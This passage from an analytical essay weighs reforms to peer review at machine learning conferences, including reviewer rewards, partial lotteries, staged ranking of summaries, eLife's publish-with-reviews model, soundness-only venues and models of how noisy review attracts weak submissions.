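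Penalties are better at getting reviews in on time than at making them good, since a reviewer can meet the deadline with a careless review. They also harm innocent co-authors and make acceptance depend on something other than the paper. At ICML's usual acceptance rate, about 130 of the 497 papers it rejected in 2026 over reviewers' banned use of LLMs would have got in. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the 497 papers belonged to 398 reviewers whom authors had supplied under the compulsory rule. This figure doesn't show that such reviewers are less honest than volunteers, since it doesn't include how many of them followed the rules.

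*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) proposes that authors rate the reviews they receive. Authors tend to give unfavourable reviews low ratings, so the conference would first release only the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions. Authors would rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions showed careful reading. They would see the weaknesses and scores only after submitting these ratings. Area chairs would see each reviewer's average over several papers, which is more reliable than a single rating. Good reviewers would earn digital badges for their academic profiles.

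Kim, Lee and Lee propose that authors rate each review before seeing its verdict or its list of weaknesses. This would remove the most obvious reason for retaliation, but authors could often guess the verdict from the tone. They would also never rate the list of weaknesses, where mistakes do the most damage, so a reviewer could earn good ratings with generous praise and still write careless criticism. Kim and colleagues also propose a length limit to discourage padding, and argue that listing strengths well requires understanding the paper. They present the scheme as an untested proposal.

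Conferences already offer some rewards. ICML gives free registration to the top quarter of its reviewers, and in 2024 ten of fourteen major AI conferences publicly named outstanding reviewers. The evidence on whether rewards work comes from outside these conferences. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) describes a field experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* in which cash made referees faster without weakening their other motives, while social incentives worked especially well on tenured professors. In a laboratory experiment by Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács, however, material rewards made reviewing worse. The same paper cites a survey of biomedical reviewers whose main reason for declining was lack of time, which public recognition does not address.

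### Changing where and how a conference draws the line

Accepting more papers lowers the flip rate, but in the 2021 recount it was little better than a lottery that accepted the same number. Accepting fewer has a clearer drawback, which is that the conference misses a larger share of the best papers. In the simulation based on NeurIPS, a conference that accepted 25% of papers found 63% of the best quarter, while one that accepted 10% found only 51% of the best tenth. Limited space at the venue is a weaker reason for selectivity than it used to be, since ICML no longer requires accepted authors to attend. But a longer list of accepted papers gives readers and employers less help in choosing.

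Rejecting weak papers early would save reviews. AAAI does this after its first set of reviews, and letting area chairs reject papers alone would need even fewer reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated an automated filter that was as accurate as one full review and rejected a fifth of submissions. It wrongly removed about one in twenty of the papers that belonged above the acceptance cutoff. An area chair who judged as well as one reviewer would wrongly remove the same share.

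Early rejection by area chairs saves less work than it seems to. An area chair with 13 papers, the average at NeurIPS in 2021, would reject two or three and save about eight reviews, but would have to read all 13 to do it. Early rejection is therefore worthwhile only if area chairs can spot weak papers much faster than a reviewer can review them. Deciding that quickly would probably lead to more mistakes, and authors would have no review to challenge.

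A partial lottery would leave clear cases to reviewers and choose at random among borderline papers. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer grants by lottery among eligible proposals, and the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots among proposals near its funding line that reviewers could not separate. These schemes show that a lottery is workable, but not that it selects better research.

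The main argument for a lottery is that it lowers the quality of accepted papers only slightly. Suppose a conference accepts the top 16% of papers by score and half of the next 18%, chosen at random. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between committees is 0.586, as at NeurIPS 2021, the accepted papers would be on average 0.93 standard deviations better than the typical submission, compared with 0.97 if the conference used scores alone. The share of accepted papers that a rerun would reject would rise from about 47% to 50%.

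A lottery among borderline papers would make decisions slightly less repeatable. However, committees could stop arguing over close calls, and an author's reputation could not influence those choices. It would also make clear to employers that luck had played a part. But someone would still have to decide which papers enter the draw, and committees would disagree about papers at the edges of the borderline group just as they now disagree about papers at the cutoff.

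### Reading summaries before papers

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a more radical redesign, in which many people judge a short summary of each paper and only the best papers get full reviews. For 1,000 submissions, it would work as follows:

| Stage | Papers in | Papers left | Work | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI checks form and basic soundness | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 AI reviews | 0 |
| Authors of other submissions rank summaries | 800 | 300 | 1,600 sets of ten | 1,600 |
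| Three people review each finalist | 300 | 245 | 900 reviews | 1,800 |

An AI system drafts a summary of each paper, and the paper's authors correct it. Each summary follows a fixed format that covers the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence for it. One author from each submission serves as a reader. Readers rank ten random summaries from best to worst, which takes about an hour, and 20 readers see each summary. Reviewers then give the finalists full reviews, checking whether the papers deliver what their summaries claim. The final ranking combines both stages.

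The total is 3,400 hours, compared with 6,000 for three two-hour reviews of every paper. This excludes the half hour authors spend correcting each submission's summary, which would add 500 hours.

The design selects better in simulation because 20 readers are far more consistent than three. With the NeurIPS 2014 single-review correlation of 0.29, the averages of two groups of three have a correlation of 0.55, and those of two groups of 20 have one of 0.89. But this assumes that a person ranking ten summaries in an hour judges each paper about as well as a reviewer who reads all of it, and nobody has tested that. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore varied the assumption:

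| Simulated conference | Acceptance of papers between the top 3% and top 10% | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staged design, as assumed | 96% | 27% |
| Ranking summaries is twice as noisy as a full review | 91% | 35% |
| Ranking summaries is three times as noisy | 86% | 40% |
| All readers share some of their errors | 82% | 44% |
| Every judgment by authors is six times as noisy | 74% | 50% |
| Three full reviews of every paper | 74% | 50% |

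The design can tolerate a lot of random error, but shared errors are a greater concern because all 20 readers see the same summary. If the summary makes a weak result sound important, or can't convey why a subtle proof matters, adding readers won't correct the error. The simulation assumed a level of shared error that fits ordinary reviews, and summaries could easily produce more. Only finalists get full reviews, so those reviews can remove an oversold paper but can't recover a good one that was already cut.

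ALMA, an observatory in Chile, has some experience with the ranking stage. Astronomers who apply for telescope time there each rank ten other applicants' proposals by merit. The observatory has handled more than 8,000 proposals this way in five rounds, and the results broadly followed the same patterns as those of the earlier expert panels. ALMA began hiding applicants' names at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. Telescope proposals are also plans, whereas machine learning papers make claims that may depend on a proof or an experiment that the summary leaves out.

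For seven in ten papers, authors would get no written human review, only the AI report and, if the paper passed the first stage, its average place in the rankings. Readers could also rank rivals' papers low. Random assignment and 20 readers per paper limit one person's effect on the rankings, and a conference could have authors rank only papers that don't compete with their own, though this would make the rankings somewhat less accurate.

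A conference could test the main assumption without using summaries to make any decisions. It could ask authors to rank summaries of papers already under review, then check whether those rankings predict the scores from a fresh set of full reviews as well as another full review does.

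## Proposals to end acceptance decisions or review before publication

The reforms so far would all still produce a list of accepted papers. Some researchers want to get rid of that list, or of review before publication altogether. They make three separate proposals, which people often run together:

| Proposal | Before publication | After publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish first | No review | Readers comment, and journals select from published papers | Parts of mathematics and physics |
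| Publish with reviews | Experts review the paper but cannot block it | Readers see the reviews | eLife |
| Check soundness only | Reviewers can reject a paper for weak evidence but not for being unimportant | Readers judge its importance | PLOS ONE, TMLR |

### The case for publishing first

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, the philosophers Heesen and Bright (2021) give the most systematic argument for publishing papers before review. Under their plan, authors would post papers on a site like arXiv when they thought them ready, and journals would review them afterward and collect the best. Heesen and Bright examine the likely effects on how efficiently science produces knowledge, and find some benefits, some effects that cancel out, some unknowns and no clear loss. They exclude the review of conference abstracts, but their argument applies to machine learning conferences, which review full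 papers and publish the ones they accept.

In *The rise and fall of peer review* (2022), a post on the blog Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni calls universal peer review a failed experiment. In a follow-up, *The dance of the naked emperors*, he objects to making everyone publish the same way but says people who find review useful should keep it.

Both arguments start from the time that review takes. Mastroianni cites an estimate that scientists spend a combined 15,000 years on reviewing every year. Heesen and Bright add that review delays publication, and they trust researchers to decide how much of other people's work to read and criticise. A published reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), objects that they leave out what it would take to switch systems and the drawbacks of having many more published papers. In machine learning, authors can already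 post preprints, so ending review would free reviewers' time but would not make most results public much sooner.

Mastroianni's main evidence that review fails comes from experiments in which reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. Elton (2024), in *A Defense of Peer Review*, replies that these experiments covered only two medical journals, and that nobody knows how much harm the errors reviewers caught would have done. Elton also cites a 1994 study at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, in which peer review improved papers on 34 of 35 quality measures.

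Mastroianni also points out that stories about fraud nearly always begin with a published paper. But that would be true even if reviewers stopped many fakes, because a fake they reject as unconvincing causes no scandal. Heesen and Bright make a better argument, that reviewers can rarely tell from reading a paper whether its data are real.

Mastroianni argues that scientists don't take review seriously, because they send rejected papers unchanged to the next journal and readily use unreviewed work. But Elton cites a 2008 survey in which 90% of 3,040 scientists agreed that review had improved their papers. Resubmitting also makes sense if decisions are noisy, since another journal may accept the paper even if most rejections are right.

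If review catches few errors, its approval may do harm. Mastroianni compares review to an inspector who certifies beef by sniffing it. He cites the paper linking vaccines to autism, which a leading journal took twelve years to retract. Heesen and Bright are less sure, acknowledging that journalists and policymakers need some sign of which work to trust. They call for research on what would replace review's approval. Elton's counterexample is LK-99, a material that researchers presented online in 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor. Experts doubted the claim from the start, but many laboratories dropped other work to test it. Elton concedes that open posting may also expose mistakes sooner.

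Mastroianni argues that science is a "strong-link problem", meaning that progress depends on the best work and bad papers do little damage. Elton disagrees, and notes that researchers wrote about 3,200 papers on cold fusion. Good work also helps only if people find it, and reading every paper under review at ICLR 2027 would take about 160 years at one per working day. Review also rarely shuts out excellent papers permanently. If reviews at NeurIPS are equally noisy for all papers, a paper better than 90% of submissions has a 67% chance of acceptance at a single conference and a 96% chance over three attempts.

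Critics worried that abolition would bring a flood of bad papers. Mastroianni answered that uploading a paper would earn no credit, so people wouldn't bother, just as nobody would bother to print a Nobel Prize certificate at home if anyone could. ArXiv's experience suggests that people would still upload them. In October 2025 its computer science section announced that it would take survey and position papers only if a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them, because language models had made such papers quick to write and the volunteer moderators could not keep up. Mastroianni could reply that authors posted them because employers still count papers. Even so, arXiv, the largest open archive in the field, now relies on journal and conference reviewers for part of its filtering and would need a substitute if they stopped.

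### Do the reruns support abolition?

Heesen and Bright argue that review can sort papers by merit only if reviewers agree, and that studies have generally found little agreement. Reviewers agree more than Heesen and Bright suggest. Journal reviewers' ratings have an average correlation of 0.34. A paper that one NeurIPS committee accepted in 2021 had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other committee, compared with 15% for a paper the first committee rejected.

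Reviewers as a whole would rate a randomly chosen rejected paper higher than a randomly chosen accepted one about one time in eight. This estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that committees accept the top quarter of papers, and that two committees' average scores for the same papers have a correlation of 0.586, as in the 2021 rerun. Such errors are common enough that a hiring committee shouldn't rely on a single decision, but a lottery would favor the lower-rated paper half the time. The reruns are therefore a poor reason to abolish review, though they are a reason to trust each decision less.

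They give more support to publishing reviews without a decision. Under the same assumptions, a committee's average score accounts for 59% of the variation in quality, compared with 32% for its decision. Readers who see the scores can tell whether a rejected paper fell just short of acceptance or far short of it.

The reruns can't show whether readers would choose better without a committee, because both groups of papers went through one. Heesen and Bright would rely more on what they call long-run credit, such as citations and prizes, because it reflects the opinion of a whole field. New graduates have had no time to earn any, so Heesen and Bright suggest that hiring committees read their papers or use the selections journals make after publication. But if a journal still asked three people to choose, its selections would be about as noisy as they are now, unless the wider response to a paper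 helped them decide.

### Reviews without acceptance at eLife

eLife, a journal of biology and medicine, has published reviews without acceptance decisions since 2023. Its editors choose which submissions to send to reviewers. The journal then publishes every reviewed paper with the reviews and a short assessment, which rates the importance of the findings from "useful" to "landmark" and the strength of the evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional". According to eLife's *Scientific Publishing* (2026), one aim is to spare authors from trying one journal after another until they find favourable reviewers.

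In late 2024, eLife lost its impact factor, a widely used average of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, because it publishes papers without reviewers' endorsement. Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, no longer gives them to journals that do this (The Publication Plan, *eLife’s peer review approach leads to loss of impact factor*, 2025). According to eLife, Clarivate offered to index only the papers with evidence rated "solid" or better, but it gives no impact factor to partially indexed journals.

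Submissions to eLife were steady under the new model, at about 510 a month in 2023 and 530 in 2024, but fell to about 240 a month in 2025. The total for 2025 was 2,853, down 55%, according to Rodgers and Pattinson, who work for the journal. Submissions fell by 18% in the UK, 40% in the US, 75% in Italy and 80% in China. The timing suggests that authors minded losing the impact factor much more than losing the acceptance decision. eLife says that more than 100 institutions and funders, over 95% of those that answered its inquiry, still count its papers when evaluating researchers, but the drop suggests that many authors doubt this or work elsewhere.

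Rodgers and Pattinson argue that the journal mainly lost weak papers. The number that editors sent for review fell by 41%, while the number they turned away fell by 61%. Editors may have lowered their standards because they had fewer papers to choose from, but reviewers' ratings of the published papers stayed about the same, which is some evidence against this.

eLife's records also bear on whether authors need the threat of rejection to improve a paper. Reviewers had first rated the evidence in 41 papers as inadequate, and 33 of these got a better rating after revision. So did 77% of the papers first rated "incomplete", eLife reports. Papers that drew unusually harsh first ratings would tend to rise on any second look, so revision may not deserve all the credit. Still, authors clearly do revise when publication is already certain, perhaps because the rating is public.

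Under the model, editors still turn away about 65% of submissions before any outside expert has reviewed them. *elife delisted* quotes a comment in which the blogger DeevyBee called this a fatal flaw. A fair rerun would also have to repeat the editors' choice, and there seems to be no such test.

A machine learning conference could adopt the idea more fully. ICLR already publishes the reviews of rejected papers, so it would mainly have to drop the acceptance label and find another way to allocate talks. eLife's editor-in-chief, Timothy Behrens, says in FQxI's *Rethinking Gatekeeping in Science* that biologists who work with machine learning are comfortable with the journal's model because their field already relies on preprints. Employers who wanted a simple list could still make one from the scores, but they would have to choose the cutoff themselves.

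### Reviewing only for soundness

*PLOS ONE*, a large general science journal, asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper's methods are sound. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which opened in 2022, similarly asks reviewers whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether at least some readers would be interested. It takes submissions all year and has no fixed number of places, so a sound paper doesn't have to compete with other papers for a place.

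This removes the question of impact, on which reviewers probably disagree most. In *Discovery Stack Pilot*, McGargill, Liu and colleagues (2026) had biomedical researchers score quality and impact separately. Over 162 reviews, the quality scores were more consistent than the impact scores. The NeurIPS committees of 2014 also agreed more about quality than impact, although the impact score had only two levels.

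A soundness standard would lower the share of accepted papers that a second committee would reject, even if reviewers agreed no more than they do now. If a venue accepted 60% of submissions and its committees' scores correlated as closely as they did at NeurIPS in 2021, that share would be about 24%. It would be 40% if papers were accepted by lottery, so much of the improvement comes from accepting more papers.

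But the experiments with planted errors suggest that reviewers are not very good at checking soundness. A soundness check also takes at least as much work as an ordinary review and leaves readers to find the important papers.

### How noisy review attracts weak papers

Reruns only cover papers that authors chose to submit. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, argue that review also discourages weak submissions, because authors have some idea of how good their papers are and don't want to waste months on a hopeless attempt.

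They set out the mathematics in an earlier version, *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025). In their model, the quality of papers follows a bell curve, and the author and reviewers each judge a paper's quality with a separate random error. A prestigious journal has room for a fixed share of all papers and takes those with the highest review scores. If submitting costs the author *c* and publication is worth *v*, the author submits only when the chance of acceptance is at least *c*/*v*, which is 20% when publication is worth five times the cost.

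For a journal with room for a fifth of all papers, the equations give these results:

| Conditions | Authors who submit | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' and reviewers' errors are as large as the spread in quality, and *v* is 5 times *c* | 55% | 37% |
| Reviewers' errors are twice as large | 66% | 31% |
| Publication is worth twice as much | 74% | 27% |

Noisier reviews give weaker papers a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit them. The journal then has to recruit less qualified reviewers or give each reviewer more work. This makes reviews even noisier, which attracts more weak papers. Bergstrom and Gross expect this cycle to settle at a heavier workload rather than end in collapse.

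The model also shows why a high flip rate can coexist with good selection. Suppose authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try an unlimited number of equally prestigious journals. Only those with the best papers will submit, and all of them will eventually get in. Each journal may repeatedly reject good papers, and a rerun would reject many that it had accepted, but every published paper is good enough to be there. Real authors know much less about how good their papers are. Those at NeurIPS 2021 greatly overestimated their chances of acceptance, so the risk of rejection probably discourages them less than the model assumes.

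As the number of papers at ICLR more than doubled between 2026 and 2027, each paper got fewer reviews and the estimated flip rate rose. This is the strongest evidence that the conference model can't keep growing in its present form. There is no comparable evidence for the other half of the cycle, that noisier reviews caused the extra submissions, because the field was growing anyway and language models had made papers faster to write.

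Publishing first would end compulsory reviewing and the discouragement it provides. If journals later selected the best papers and employers rewarded those selections, authors would compete for them and the cycle could start again. eLife's approach removes one step from the cycle, because a reviewed paper doesn't need to go to another journal. A public rating of "inadequate" may also deter weak submissions more than a private rejection does. A soundness-only journal reduces submissions to prestigious venues only if authors submit to it first. TMLR is therefore unlikely to reduce submissions to NeurIPS while a NeurIPS paper does more for a career.

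Bergstrom and Gross suggest lowering the rewards for publishing in selective venues, though no journal or university can do that alone. They also suggest paying reviewers, and passing reviews on when a rejected paper moves to another journal. Passing reviews on would save a lot of work, but novice reviewers for ICML gave lower scores to papers they knew another conference had rejected, so one unlucky rejection could hurt a paper's chances at the next journal. Bergstrom and Gross are wary of submission fees, which would favour authors at rich institutions.

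### Who loses if readers rely on names

Readers without a list of accepted papers may default to authors they already know. Heesen and Bright consider this one of the two main difficulties for their plan. Sociologists call it the Matthew effect, in which famous researchers get more credit than others for similar work and use that credit to obtain the money and positions that make the next success easier.

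Elton argues that double-blind review protects newcomers because reviewers judge their papers without seeing their names, and because at least two experts are guaranteed to read them. *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* likewise argues that Heesen and Bright overlooked benefits of review, including protection from bias. Heesen and Bright had already answered part of this by noting that reviewers also favour prestigious authors, and that a researcher can get ahead by finding good work that others have ignored. In their view, nobody knows whether the Matthew effect would be stronger with or without review.

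At ICLR, authors from less prestigious institutions had only a small and uncertain disadvantage, but ICLR had assigned reviewers to read their papers. Readers who choose what to read can skip unknown authors entirely, and no study of conference reviewers can measure how often they would.

Mastroianni had a more encouraging experience when he posted an unreviewed psychology paper online and thousands of people read it. He told Elton that the paper took off after an automated account tweeted the link, before he had mentioned it on his blog. Elton replied that the subject had mass appeal. A doctoral student with a new proof about optimisation could not count on the same response. Elton also said that only 5–10% of the comments on the blog offered criticism or useful scientific feedback.

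eLife's model offers newcomers only part of the protection. Papers that get past the editors are certain to have expert readers, but the journal reviews only papers that are already public as preprints, so editors can see who wrote them when they decide which third to send out. Authors in countries where employers insist on an impact factor have also lost a place to publish.

To help neglected authors, Heesen and Bright suggest that editors could seek reviews for newly published papers, so that each gets a minimum number of readers. In a field that produces tens of thousands of papers a year, this would bring back much of the reviewing work that abolishing review before publication was supposed to save.
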